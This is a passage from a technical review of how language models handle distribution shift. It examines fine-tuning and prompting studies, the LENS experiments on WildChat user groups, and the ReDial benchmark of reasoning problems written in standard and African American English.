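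Effective robustness declined even though accuracy on the shifted images was still rising, because the models were improving faster on the original images. Eventually, their accuracy on the shifted images was only what the trend predicts for any model with the same accuracy on the original ones.

Andreassen and colleagues tested whether forgetting explains the loss of effective robustness during fine-tuning, since a network that learns a new task often gets worse at an old one. Tuning lowered one network's accuracy on its pretraining task from 69% to 39%. Mixing pretraining images into the tuning data kept that accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more of its effective robustness.

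Another possibility is that tuning changes the model's internal features unevenly. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with *linear probing*, which freezes the pretrained network and trains only a new final layer. Across ten image shifts, fine-tuning was more accurate on the original data (85.1% against 82.9%) but less accurate on the shifted data (59.3% against 66.2%).

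Their explanation works even in a tiny model. Suppose each input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is their sum. The model computes v(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ are pretrained features and v is the new final layer. Pretraining has found perfect features, b₁ = b₂ = 1, and v starts at 0. In every training example, x₂ = 0.

Linear probing changes only v, which rises to 1 and makes the model correct on all inputs. Fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together until their product is 1. If the steps are very small, b₁² − v² stays at its starting value of 1, so training ends at b₁ ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79. b₂ stays at 1 because the training data don't affect it. The fine-tuned model makes no errors on its training distribution, but it gives x₂ only 79% of the correct weight. Stopping early would not help, because v approaches 0.79 from below.

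Kumar and colleagues saw the same thing in real networks. Even when they used the shifted data to choose when to stop training, fine-tuning reached only 61.3% on those data, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. Training the final layer first and then the whole network gave 85.7% on the original data and 68.9% on the shifted data, better than either method alone.

Distorted features cannot be the whole explanation, because Andreassen and colleagues found that robustness also faded when they trained only the last layer, which leaves the features unchanged. The choice of tests helps reconcile this with the study by Kumar and colleagues, in which such training, called linear probing, lost to fine-tuning on just two of the ten shifts. Both of those shifts closely imitate the original data, and Andreassen and colleagues did most of their work on them. Distortion probably matters more when the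 shift is large.

It is less certain that any of this carries over from images to text. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that language models tuned on mathematical reasoning did better on other material, for the same gain in mathematics, when training limited how much the main directions of the pretrained weights changed. *SAFT* (2024) also found better results on shifted text from changing fewer weights. But Awadalla and colleagues found no benefit from freezing most parameters, so it may matter which weights change and how.

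One of their other results does fit the theory, in which the damage comes from an untrained final layer. Among models tuned on only a few examples, those that kept their own output layer were more robust than those given a new one. Instruction tuning normally keeps the output layer too, so chatbots may have less of this distortion than classifiers do.

### A second comparison, on five tasks

*Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced BOSS, a benchmark of five tasks. Each task has one original dataset and three shifted ones. The researchers fine-tuned small models on the original datasets and also prompted several larger models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. The table compares the small models with GPT-3.5 Turbo prompted without examples. Scores are percentages of the maximum, and scores for shifted data are averaged over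 the three datasets.

| Task | Original data, fine-tuned | Original data, GPT-3.5 | Shifted data, fine-tuned | Shifted data, GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 85.6 | 57.5 | 73.3 |
| Toxicity | 88.6 | 76.1 | 59.6 | 68.7 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 89.4 | 68.8 | 45.5 | 48.9 |
| Finding names of people, places and so on | 79.9 | 36.5 | 54.2 | 38.3 |
| Questions about a passage | 93.1 | 81.2 | 50.8 | 54.2 |

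The fine-tuned models scored higher than GPT-3.5 in every comparison on original data, but GPT-3.5 scored higher in four of the five on shifted data. Its lead in question answering came entirely from the *Jeopardy!* dataset, where it scored 64.4 and the fine-tuned model scored 37.5. On questions about CNN articles, the fine-tuned model scored 16 points higher.

However, the BOSS benchmark is biased against fine-tuned models. Yuan and colleagues wanted difficult shifts, so they favoured datasets on which a fine-tuned model did badly, without selecting any for GPT-3.5's failures. For sentiment, they left out a set of film reviews on which the fine-tuned model scored 92.7% and included another on which it scored 75.2%. Several of the chosen datasets also contain examples that people or programs had designed to fool models.

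Prompting compares less well with fine-tuning when both are applied to the same model. Yuan and colleagues tested the three-billion-parameter T5 both ways, and the fully fine-tuned version scored higher than the zero-shot version on 13 of the 15 shifted datasets. Much of GPT-3.5's advantage may therefore come from its being a stronger model rather than from the lack of task-specific tuning.

BOSS also showed that a single trend line, the baseline for effective robustness, can be a poor fit. For most tasks, shifted scores rose linearly with original scores. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, shifted scores usually fell at first and then rose as original scores increased. Yuan and colleagues suggest that weaker models first learn shortcuts such as counting shared words, and only stronger models get past them.

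### The same model, prompted and tuned

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, argued that earlier studies had compared large prompted models with small fine-tuned ones. They fine-tuned and prompted the same seven OPT models, with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, using the same number of examples for each method. Their shifted test used the kind of shared-words examples that many of McCoy and colleagues' classifiers had got wrong.

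With 16 examples, fine-tuning roughly matched or beat in-context learning. In the 13-billion-parameter model, it led by 11 points after training on one dataset and by 8 after training on another. In the largest model, the two methods were within 2 points of each other. Fine-tuning the larger models on more examples raised their accuracy on the shifted test.

This result can be consistent with the decline in effective robustness that Awadalla and colleagues saw between 16 and 1,024 examples, because the two groups measured different things. Mosbach and colleagues report accuracy on the shifted data, while effective robustness is that accuracy minus the accuracy the trend predicts. Tuning can raise accuracy on shifted data and lower effective robustness, as it did in the image classifiers. Tuning may therefore improve the model for someone whose text differs from the tuning data, but improve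 it more for everyone else.

In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) removed the influence of pretraining by inventing languages with artificial grammars. They gave 18 open models sample strings from a language, either as tuning data or in the prompt, and tested whether the models assigned higher probability to new grammatical strings than to slightly altered, ungrammatical ones. Fine-tuning was usually better on the language the samples came from. On other languages the two methods did equally well, and both worked only when the other language was close to the first.

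Ghosh and colleagues also criticise Awadalla and colleagues for tuning too briefly, for two to five passes through the data. Longer tuning might have raised the fine-tuned models' scores. It seems less likely to have raised their effective robustness if they behave like image classifiers, whose effective robustness declined as training went on.

In-context learning does better than fine-tuning in some tests of reasoning from new facts. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and asked for their reverse. On an existing dataset about fictional celebrities, the model got almost every reversal right with the facts in its prompt and almost none after ordinary fine-tuning. When the researchers added model-generated rephrasings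 of the facts and inferences from them to the tuning data, the fine-tuned model did about as well as the prompted one. Its earlier trouble with reversals came largely from how little the tuning data varied, much as RoBERTa's trouble with dialect did.

Two papers from 2026 also give mixed results. In *Zero-Shot versus Fine-Tuned Transformers for Sentence-Level Media Bias Detection*, fine-tuned models lost 15 to 21 points when they moved to a new collection of news sentences, while a zero-shot RoBERTa lost 9. But the fine-tuned RoBERTa led by 0.70 to 0.54 on the new collection. These were small models of an older kind. *From Specialization to Generalization* tuned a language model with four billion parameters on several hate speech datasets at once. On a dataset left out of the tuning, the tuned model generally beat zero-shot prompting of the same base model, which suggests that tuning on varied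 data can also help with unfamiliar data.

Prompted models have also closed much of the gap with fine-tuned models on the original data. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), the three leading zero-shot systems average between zero and about two points behind a model fine-tuned for each dataset. If this holds for other tasks, narrow fine-tuning helps less than it did in 2022, when it gave an advantage of over 10 points on SQuAD.

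### What counts as unfamiliar to a prompted model

A zero-shot model has not been trained on SQuAD, so there is no reason for it to do especially well on SQuAD compared with other tests. A line fitted to models with SQuAD training will therefore naturally run below models without it. Critics could fairly call this a lack of specialisation rather than robustness, but the lack of specialisation is what matters for the question of whether narrow tuning causes the classifiers' weakness.

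The solved examples in a prompt form a small distribution of their own, which can differ from that of the test questions. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), small models did up to 36% worse when the examples came from a different sentiment dataset from the test questions, while the performance of large models stayed steady. This is weak evidence about distribution shift because both datasets consist of film reviews and the experiment used only 100 test questions per condition.

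The models may also have seen the shifted data in pretraining. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that its test sets are out of distribution for the models. Yuan and colleagues accept that a good score could reflect memory, and count only text published after a model's training cutoff as a confirmed shift. But memory cannot easily explain the decline from 16 to 1,024 examples, because the pretraining data were the same throughout.

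Dialect is a harder case for prompted models than most of these datasets. The fifteen sets differ from SQuAD mainly in topic and source. Some include informal writing from Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, but none contains the same questions rewritten in another variety of English. News, Wikipedia and web forums are also common in pretraining data. A prompted model can avoid specialising in SQuAD and still do poorly on a dialect that was rare in its pretraining data.

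Most of the prompted models in these experiments had no instruction or preference tuning either. Chatbots have had both, usually on many kinds of prompts, so they differ from both untuned models and narrow classifiers. Seegmiller and Preum varied the real user prompts used in such tuning to find out whether it favours some users.

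## Chat models tuned on one group's prompts and tested on another's

In the LENS study, Seegmiller and Preum tuned several copies of the same pretrained model, each on prompts from a different set of users. Because only the tuning data differed, this is the most direct test of tuning mismatch in chat models. Copies tuned on one group's prompts usually performed worse than copies tuned on the test group's own prompts, by wide margins when the shift was between user groups or between places. However, the size of the shift doesn't easily explain these margins, and the study lacks a baseline that would help explain them.

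### How the experiment worked

The prompts came from a public chatbot. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, describe how they offered free access to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 to anyone who agreed to have their conversations published. They collected about a million conversations from some 205,000 internet addresses. Seegmiller and Preum kept the conversations labelled as English, took the first prompt and first answer from each, and divided them in three ways:

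- By time, into twelve equal parts in order of date, which they call months.
- By user group, according to when an address first appeared (early, middle or late) and how many prompts it sent per day (few, some or many). Eight of the nine combinations had enough data.
- By place, using California, Massachusetts, Michigan, New York, Pennsylvania, Krasnodar Krai, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

In one test, the target group is late users who sent many prompts. One copy of the model is tuned on the prompts and answers of a different group, such as early users who sent few. A second copy, the *oracle*, is tuned on other prompts from the target group. Both copies then answer the same 100 new prompts from the target group, and GPT-4o picks the better answer or declares a tie.

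Tuning on each user group and testing on every other gives 56 settings. Doing the same with the nine places gives 72, and comparisons across time add 64, for a total of 192. Three base models, Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion, were each tuned on 27 sets of prompts, which made 81 tuned models. Each was trained on 10,000 prompts, or 5,000 for places, in a single pass using LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones.

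The table shows how the mismatched models performed against the oracles, averaged over the three base models. MAUVE measures how similar the two sets of prompts are, and a score of 1 means they are the same.

| Split | MAUVE | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44.4% | 37.1% | 15.9% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87.2% | 1.8% | 9.3% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88.2% | 1.0% | 8.8% |

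Model size made little difference. Across user groups, the smaller Qwen model lost 88% of comparisons and the larger one 89%.

### What a 73% loss rate means

Seegmiller and Preum summarise these results as "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the average share of head-to-head comparisons that the mismatched models lost. It doesn't measure a fall in accuracy or how much worse their answers were. If GPT-4o judged the oracle's answer slightly better every time, the loss rate would be 100%, even if most users would hardly notice the difference.

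If two equally good models tied as often as the models in the time comparisons did, each would lose about 41% of the comparisons, so a loss rate of 44% is a small disadvantage. Excluding ties, the oracle won 54% of the time comparisons, 98% of those between user groups and 99% of those between places.

Better tuning data for some groups can't alone explain the last two figures. A model tuned on better data would tend to win on both groups' prompts, and since each pair of groups appears in both directions, the oracle's wins and losses would roughly balance in the average. Instead, the oracle nearly always won, whichever group supplied the test prompts.

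### Measuring the shift with MAUVE

Researchers designed MAUVE to compare machine-written text with human text, but it can compare any two collections. A language model first turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that similar prompts get similar lists, and a clustering program sorts them into groups. P and Q are then the proportions of each collection that fall into each cluster. MAUVE compares both with mixtures of the two, R_λ = λP + (1 − λ)Q, where λ runs from 0 to 1. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

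KL(P‖R) = Σ P_i log(P_i / R_i),

which is zero if P and R are the same and grows when P has a large share in clusters where R has little. Each λ gives a point with the coordinates

(exp(−c KL(Q‖R_λ)), exp(−c KL(P‖R_λ))),

where c is a scaling constant. The MAUVE score is the area under the curve through these points.

If P and Q are identical, both divergences are zero for every λ, all the points lie at (1, 1), and the area is 1. If P and Q have no cluster in common, the points are ((1 − λ)^c, λ^c), and the area is 0.004 with the usual c = 5. Random samples of English WildChat prompts scored 0.96 against each other. The average score of 0.05 between places is therefore close to the score for no overlap.

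The documentation for *MAUVE* recommends using the scores only for relative comparisons, with at least a few thousand texts on each side. Seegmiller and Preum used 1,000, and scores varied widely between settings, so the difference between 0.54 for time and 0.61 for user groups may not mean much by itself. But user groups were also closer together than months on their three other measures. On one of these, perplexity, user groups were no further apart than random samples.

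The mismatched models still lost twice as often across user groups as across time. For example, prompts from Tokyo and California had a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average across time, but models tuned on Tokyo's prompts lost 77% of comparisons on California's.

Within the time split, the shift and the loss both grew as the tuning data became older. Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, found a similar pattern with pretraining data. When they translated a single task into several languages, a model did worse in languages less like its pretraining data. Across different English tasks, none of the similarity measures they tested, including MAUVE, correlated significantly with accuracy. The size of a shift may help predict the loss when little else changes, but the three LENS splits differ in several other ways.

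### Why the time comparison is milder

In the time split, the oracle is barely specialized to the test month. If the test prompts come from month 7, the oracle is tuned on a sample from months 0 to 7, so only about an eighth of its data come from the test month. Half of its data come from months 0 to 3, the same period used to tune one of its rivals. In this setting, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost 53% of comparisons and won 30%. An oracle for a user group is tuned only on that group, while its rival is tuned only on another. This difference in training data could explain much of the gap between 44% and 87%, even if users did not differ in how they write.

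The small remaining disadvantage may come from the WildChat answers that the models were tuned to imitate, rather than from the prompts. GPT-4 wrote about a quarter of those answers overall, but according to Zhao and colleagues it handled more conversations than GPT-3.5 from January 2024 onwards. Oracles in the time split always have access to later data than the models they are compared with, so some of them learned from more GPT-4 answers. GPT-4o may have preferred the style of GPT-4, the better model.

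### Near-copies in the tuning and test data

An oracle could also win because it was tuned on prompts nearly identical to the test prompts. Seegmiller and Preum kept the two sets separate, but they describe removing only exact duplicates. They report 479,000 English conversations both before and after that step, so it is unclear how many they removed.

WildChat contains many near-copies. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) removed them from the English conversations, which cut the total by about a fifth, from 478,498 to 384,336. Many of the near-copies come from a few very active users. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found that 2% of the users who asked for fiction accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations. One user sent over 30 versions of a request for a time-travel story about a news editor, changing a few details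 each time.

A search for exact duplicates would remove none of the 30 versions. If they came from one address, they would fall into one user group, and random sampling could put some in the oracle's tuning data and others in the test set. A model tuned on another group would have none of them in its tuning data. In the time split, both models could have learned from earlier versions, which would make the oracle's advantage smaller. Naous and colleagues avoided the problem in their own experiments by putting all of a user's conversations on the same side of the split.

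The example prompts in Seegmiller and Preum's paper suggest that heavy users also shaped the split by place. Both Pennsylvania prompts ask for a script about college sports, and both Massachusetts prompts ask for a "vividly detailed" story. Each pair looks more like one person's habit than a statewide one. If so, a MAUVE score near zero between places may largely reflect who used the website most.

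Even so, near-copies probably can't explain the whole result. Suppose that a fifth of the test prompts had near-copies in the oracle's tuning data and the oracle won all of those comparisons. If the two models were equally good on the rest, with 9% ties, the mismatched model would still win about 36% of all comparisons, but it won 2% across user groups.

The losses were also too uniform for near-copies to explain. Near-copies should be rarest among light users, who sent few prompts a day, and tests on these users make up a quarter of the user-group settings. If results have a standard deviation of s, the average of a fraction f of them can't differ from the overall average by more than s√((1 − f)/f). Here s is about 4 points and f is 1/4, so the limit is about 7 points. The mismatched models must therefore have lost roughly 80% or more of comparisons even on light users' prompts.

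### French prompts and the judge

Some prompts in the place split were not in English. One prompt from Paris that passed the language filter is a request in French for help with documentation. An oracle tuned on Parisian prompts would have seen more such requests than a model tuned on prompts from Michigan. But this should matter much less in the 20 of the 72 place settings that compare two American states. The standard deviation between places was about 5 points, so by the same formula the average loss rate in those 20 settings can't have been much below 80%.

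GPT-4o's verdicts are another possible source of error, because language models used as judges often favour an answer because of its position. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges had to choose between two answers, with no ties allowed. Depending on the judge, they picked the same position after the answers were swapped for 24% to 53% of pairs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of the LENS judge, favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions.

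Seegmiller and Preum told GPT-4o to avoid position bias but don't mention swapping the order of the answers. Readers can't check the order in the first version of their public repository, which contains only a notice that the code is still to come. If the oracle's answer always came first, position bias could have raised its win rate and so inflated all three loss rates. But the same bias should also have appeared in the time comparisons, where wins and losses were nearly even, so it is unlikely to be the main reason the other two loss rates are so much higher.

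### The missing baseline

Seegmiller and Preum compared random samples of prompts to find out what MAUVE score to expect without a shift, but they report no such baseline for the loss rate. To get one, they could have tuned two models on different samples from the same user group and compared them on new prompts from that group. Wins and losses should be about equal without a shift, so a large imbalance would point to a fault in the comparison.

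A second control would tune the oracle on some members of a group and test it on others. If the oracle still won nearly every comparison, its advantage would come from something the group's members have in common. If most of the advantage disappeared, it would have come from the habits of particular people. The difference matters for dialect because a community shares it, unlike one person's favourite story or prompt template.

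The closest published comparison is by Zhao and colleagues, who tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on WildChat and compared it with Vicuna, which other researchers had tuned from the same version on a different collection of conversations. With GPT-4 as the judge, the WildChat model won 31% of comparisons, lost 20% and tied 49%. The test used a separate set of questions, so neither model had a LENS oracle's advantage of being tested on the kind of prompts it was tuned on. The result still shows that tuning one pretrained model on two different collections can produce answers that a judge often can't tell apart.

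Against that background, losing 87% of comparisons and winning 2% is a remarkable result for models trained for one pass over 10,000 prompts. Near-copies, the judge and real differences between users may each have contributed. The 87% and 88% figures are therefore weak evidence of how much a change of users harms a chat model, although some of the effect is probably real.

### From narrow tuning to broadly tuned chatbots

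The results apply most directly to a company that tunes a small model on its own customers' messages and then gains a different kind of customer. Seegmiller and Preum mention customer service and medical dialogue as examples. A general chatbot learns from a much wider mixture. To instruction-tune Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues combined WildChat prompts with material on science, following detailed instructions and using software tools. They also replaced old GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers with answers from GPT-4.1, so the quality of the answers no longer depended on when a user wrote. For a model like this, users in Michigan are a small part of the tuning data rather than absent from it.

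Tuning on a broad range of prompts seems to help a model predict unfamiliar ones. Zhao and colleagues tuned copies of Llama 2 on the user prompts from different collections and measured how well each copy predicted the prompts in the others. The copy tuned on WildChat predicted the prompts in two of the other collections better than any model except those tuned on the collections themselves. However, a model can predict a prompt well and still answer it badly.

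Broadly tuned chatbots can also struggle with realistic users. Naous and colleagues trained a model on WildChat to write the user's side of a conversation, and had GPT-4o solve programming and mathematics problems for it. GPT-4o solved 57.4% of them, compared with 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user. The trained simulator used more varied wording but also revealed its request bit by bit, so some of the 17-point drop may come from missing or late information rather than from a failure to handle the user's style.

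None of these experiments isolates the effect of dialect. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that different varieties of English may explain part of the shift between places, but WildChat doesn't record which variety a person writes, and users in different places also ask for different things. To separate the effect of dialect from that of content, researchers need parallel pairs, in which the same request is written in two varieties.

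## The same reasoning problems in standard and African American English

ReDial is a benchmark of 1,216 reasoning problems, each written in both standard English and African American English. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* and tested 13 models, almost all of which scored clearly lower on the dialect versions. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) repeated the test with newer models and corrected data and still found a gap, though a smaller one. It is less certain how much of the gap comes from dialect, because rewriting the problems also changed their style and sometimes, it seems, their meaning.

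### How speakers rewrote the questions

The questions are 314 programming problems, 300 mathematical word problems, 362 logic puzzles and 240 planning problems, all taken from seven existing benchmarks. Each has a known correct answer or tests that a correct program must pass, so the scores don't depend on a judge's opinion, unlike the scores in the study by Seegmiller and Preum.

Lin and colleagues hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite the questions, choosing people with a background in computer science for the programming problems. The speakers had to leave numbers, units, names and code unchanged but could add filler words to make a question sound natural. A second speaker checked each rewrite for naturalness. People who did not speak the dialect checked that the rewrites kept the essential information, and GPT-4o flagged rewrites that might no longer match the original.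 The researchers reviewed the flagged rewrites and sent faulty ones back to the speakers.

In one planning problem, the task is to find the shortest time in which someone could go fishing for the first time. The steps are to drive to a shop (10 minutes), compare fishing poles (30), buy a pole (5), buy bait (5), drive to a lake (20) and rent a boat (15). Buying the pole and buying the bait can happen at the same time, so the answer is 80 minutes rather than the 85 that the steps add up to. The standard version gives the order of the steps in sentences such as "Step 1 must precede step 2," where the dialect version has "You gotta deal with 1 before hittin' the 2."

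The rewrites add casual style and a few typos as well as changing the dialect. One programming problem includes "Aight, Listen" and "feel me?", and a mathematical one has "tehn" for "then". A ReDial gap therefore measures the combined effect of all three. Lin and colleagues would count some of the casual style as part of the dialect, since its speakers share conversational habits as well as grammar.

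### The scores of 2024 models

On average, the 13 models answered 59.7% of the standard questions and 52.9% of the dialect questions correctly, a drop of 6.8 points, or a little over 10% in relative terms. The drop was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o lost 11.6 points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 5.5, and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, lost 2.6. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier and are far behind current ones.

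Larger models were not reliably more robust. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 lost 6.6 points, while the 8-billion-parameter version lost 0.9. The results also showed no obvious effect of pretraining data. Microsoft pretrained its Phi-3 models on carefully selected "textbook" data, which presumably contained little dialect. The Phi-3 models lost between 4.6 and 10.9 points, while two Mistral models lost 8.3 and 11.4. This comparison doesn't support the explanation that models do worse on dialect because they saw little of it in pretraining, but it is only weak evidence against it because the models differ in many other ways.

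### Most of GPT-4o's gap is in planning

GPT-4o's score on planning problems fell from 78.3% in standard English to 31.2% in African American English. Calculating how much this drop contributed to the model's total gap requires converting the percentages back into numbers of questions.

The headings "Logic" and "Math" are swapped in the published results by task. GPT-4o's score of 93.3% on standard questions appears under "Logic", but the appendix gives that score for both collections of mathematical problems. GPT-4o's four task scores also produce the published overall score of 83.2% when the headings are exchanged, but would produce 83.8% with the headings as printed. The averages across all models have the same error.

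The table shows the corrected results. The last column comes from a second run, in which Lin and colleagues told the model to think step by step.

| Task | Questions | Correct in standard English | Correct in dialect | Net loss | Net loss with step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 314 | 248 | 239 | 9 | 3 |
| Mathematics | 300 | 280 | 279 | 1 | 9 |
| Logic | 362 | 296 | 278 | 18 | 16 |
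| Planning | 240 | 188 | 75 | 113 | 24 |
| All | 1,216 | 1,012 | 871 | 141 | 52 |

Planning accounts for 113 of the 141 lost questions, or 80% of the gap. On the other three tasks, GPT-4o lost a net 28 questions out of 976, a gap of 2.9 points. The step-by-step prompt reduced the total gap from 11.6 points to 4.3. All of that improvement came from planning, as the net loss on the other tasks was 28 questions with either prompt.

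GPT-4o may therefore have interpreted most of the dialect planning problems correctly but written out its steps less often than it did for the standard versions. Planning problems are very hard to solve without writing out the steps. In Yang's rerun, the newer GPT-5.5 solved 96.4% of the standard planning problems when it reasoned step by step and 17.3% when the prompt told it not to. If the casual wording led GPT-4o to answer immediately more often, its score would fall sharply even if it had interpreted every sentence correctly. Counting how often it wrote out its steps in each version would test this.

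GPT-4o is unusual in this respect, because averaged over the 13 models, the lost questions were spread almost evenly over the four tasks. Lin and colleagues ran the main test with no randomness in the models' choice of words. When they added some, GPT-4o's overall gap generally shrank but did not disappear.

### Is dialect just unfamiliar text?

The models found the dialect questions much less predictable than the standard ones. For Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, average perplexity was 9.4 on the standard questions and 17.5 on the dialect questions. Unfamiliar text might itself lower a model's score, so Lin and colleagues built a *matched-noise control* by adding, deleting and replacing characters and words in the standard questions until their perplexity exceeded that of the dialect versions. They tested three models as they increased the noise.

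Llama 3.1 and the medium-sized Phi-3 did worse on African American English than on noisy standard English of similar perplexity, so the improbability of the text can't explain their whole gap between dialect and standard English. It might explain the whole gap for Phi-3-Mini, the smallest of the three models, which did not show the same pattern.

The typing-error control is less informative about thin pretraining coverage. A model that had seen very little African American English could recover a misspelt word without knowing that "finna" means "about to". The control also cannot detect whether rewriting changed the task, because a human rewriter can accidentally turn a question into a different but sensible one, which random typing errors rarely do.

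Yang's rerun includes a similar comparison on nine small models (1 to 12 billion parameters). Dialect lowered their accuracy by 3.09 points on average. Five kinds of character noise and translation into other languages lowered it by 0.04 to 1.23 points. Dialect raised the perplexity of the questions by about 65%, while randomly deleting 15% of the characters roughly doubled it, so the models lost more accuracy on dialect even though it was more predictable than the text with deletions.

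The small losses from translation are surprising, though, because the languages include Khmer and Yoruba, which models of this size usually handle poorly. Perhaps the models got so many questions wrong in English that they had little accuracy left to lose. In that case the noise figures could also be too low, and the contrast with dialect would be harder to interpret.

### Human rewriting and grammatical rules

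Lin and colleagues also tested whether the known grammar of the dialect could account for the gap. They used the rules from *Multi-VALUE* to add features of African American English to the standard questions, at four densities up to the maximum, and tested five models on the altered questions. Scores generally fell as the density rose, so the grammar matters. But for every model except Phi-3-Mini, even the highest density lowered scores much less than the human rewrites did.

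The researchers concluded that rules miss important parts of the dialect, such as its idioms. For example, speakers often wrote "wrap it up" where the standard instructions tell the model to "encode" its answer. The words that best distinguished the two versions included "up", "in", "gon" and "gotta". The more of these words a question contained, the more GPT-4o's performance tended to fall. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.32, compared with 0.26 for a list of 12 well-known dialect words.

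These correlations are modest, and differences between tasks may explain part of them. The fishing problem uses "gotta" in all six of its ordering rules. If other planning problems are similar, such words are most common in planning, the task where GPT-4o did worst, and the correlation would appear even if the words were harmless. Calculating the correlation separately for each task would remove this problem.

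The difference between human and rule-based rewrites may also exist because people changed some of the problems while rewriting them. A rule that drops "is" or doubles a negative makes a small, predictable change, while a person who rephrases a whole paragraph has many more chances to leave out a detail or make it ambiguous. Human rewrites are still better evidence of how people write.

### Restating the question first

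Lin and colleagues told models to restate each question in standard English before answering, which should close the gap if the models can translate the dialect. Scores generally rose on both versions, but the dialect scores with restatement were still below the standard English scores without it. The answers also tended to be longer, which usually makes them cost more.

This rules out the explanation that the models understand the dialect perfectly and only need a reminder to translate it. A model may still restate the question wrongly because it never learned the dialect well. The dialect rewrite of the question may itself be faulty, and a correct restatement would keep the fault. The dialect text also stays in the prompt, so a model could still respond differently to certain writers. The final scores can't distinguish these cases, but speakers of the dialect could by checking the restatements.

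None of the three controls tests for a mismatch between the tuning data and the dialect. Lin and colleagues did not tune a model on dialect, because dialect data are hard to collect in large amounts.

### Newer models on corrected data

For the rerun, Yang rebuilt ReDial from the seven original benchmarks, with 1,200 pairs. Yang tested eight models with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and with one that forbade it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the four tasks weighted equally.

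| Model | Standard, step by step | Dialect, step by step | Gap, step by step | Gap without steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1 | 86.7 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3, larger | 92.3 | 87.9 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion parameters | 81.1 | 79.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 73.7 | 69.3 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 55.9 | 50.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |
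| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 66.7 | 65.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 63.9 | 59.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 |

Every model did worse on the problems in African American English, with or without written reasoning. The gaps are smaller than most of the 2024 gaps, and none is close to GPT-4o's steep drop. GPT-5.5 solved about 10 fewer programming problems, 13 fewer logic puzzles, 6 fewer mathematical problems and 8 fewer planning problems in dialect. The rest of the paper looks for the source of the gap in tokenizers, pretraining and reward models.

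GPT-5.5 shows no sign of progress over o1, however. Its gap of 3.1 points is slightly larger than o1's 2.6, although the two figures come from different versions of the data. GPT-5.5 got 8.9% of the standard questions wrong and 12.0% of the dialect questions, about a third more. A three-point gap is more serious for a model that is usually right, because it increases the number of errors by a larger proportion.

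### Did the rewriting change the questions?

Yang's list of errors in ReDial helps readers judge how much of the gap comes from altered tasks. It includes missing spaces, changed characters, wrong names and 16 duplicate questions. In several programming problems, Lin and colleagues had replaced function names with "python_function" and accidentally replaced other words too. In one, "newman conway sequence" became "newman conway python_function".

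But Yang mostly repaired the standard side of the pairs. Where ReDial differed from an original benchmark, the rerun used the original, and GPT-5 Mini corrected the grammar of one set of mathematical problems. Such repairs could widen the gap, because they make the standard questions clearer without making the dialect versions more faithful. In other cases they might narrow it, because Lin and colleagues had clarified some vague programming problems before the speakers rewrote them, and Yang restored the original wording on the standard side.

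The repairs seem to have made little difference overall. Llama 3.1 70B, the only model in both studies, had a gap of about 5.0 points on the original ReDial and 4.4 on Yang's version, with step-by-step prompting and the four tasks weighted equally. Errors in the standard English versions are therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the gap.

A more serious possibility is that the dialect versions contain errors. Lin and colleagues describe a problem about a baker that GPT-4o got wrong by assuming that Sunday's sales of apple pie exceeded Saturday's by 15 boxes. GPT-4o's response pointed out that this contradicted an earlier statement that the difference was 4. However, the dialect version does contain the words "15 more boxes of apple pie". If the original gave 15 as Sunday's total, as the researchers' account implies, the rewriter changed the problem by adding "more", and the contradiction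 GPT-4o identified was real.

Another of the study's examples is the instruction "you gon' write a python function, python_function". GPT-4o didn't take this as an instruction to name the function, and a program with the wrong name fails every test, even if the rest of the code is correct. A person might easily have made the same mistake. Failures like this may also explain the study's strangest result, in which the small version of Phi-3 passed 63.3% of one set of programming problems in standard English and 16.7% in dialect.

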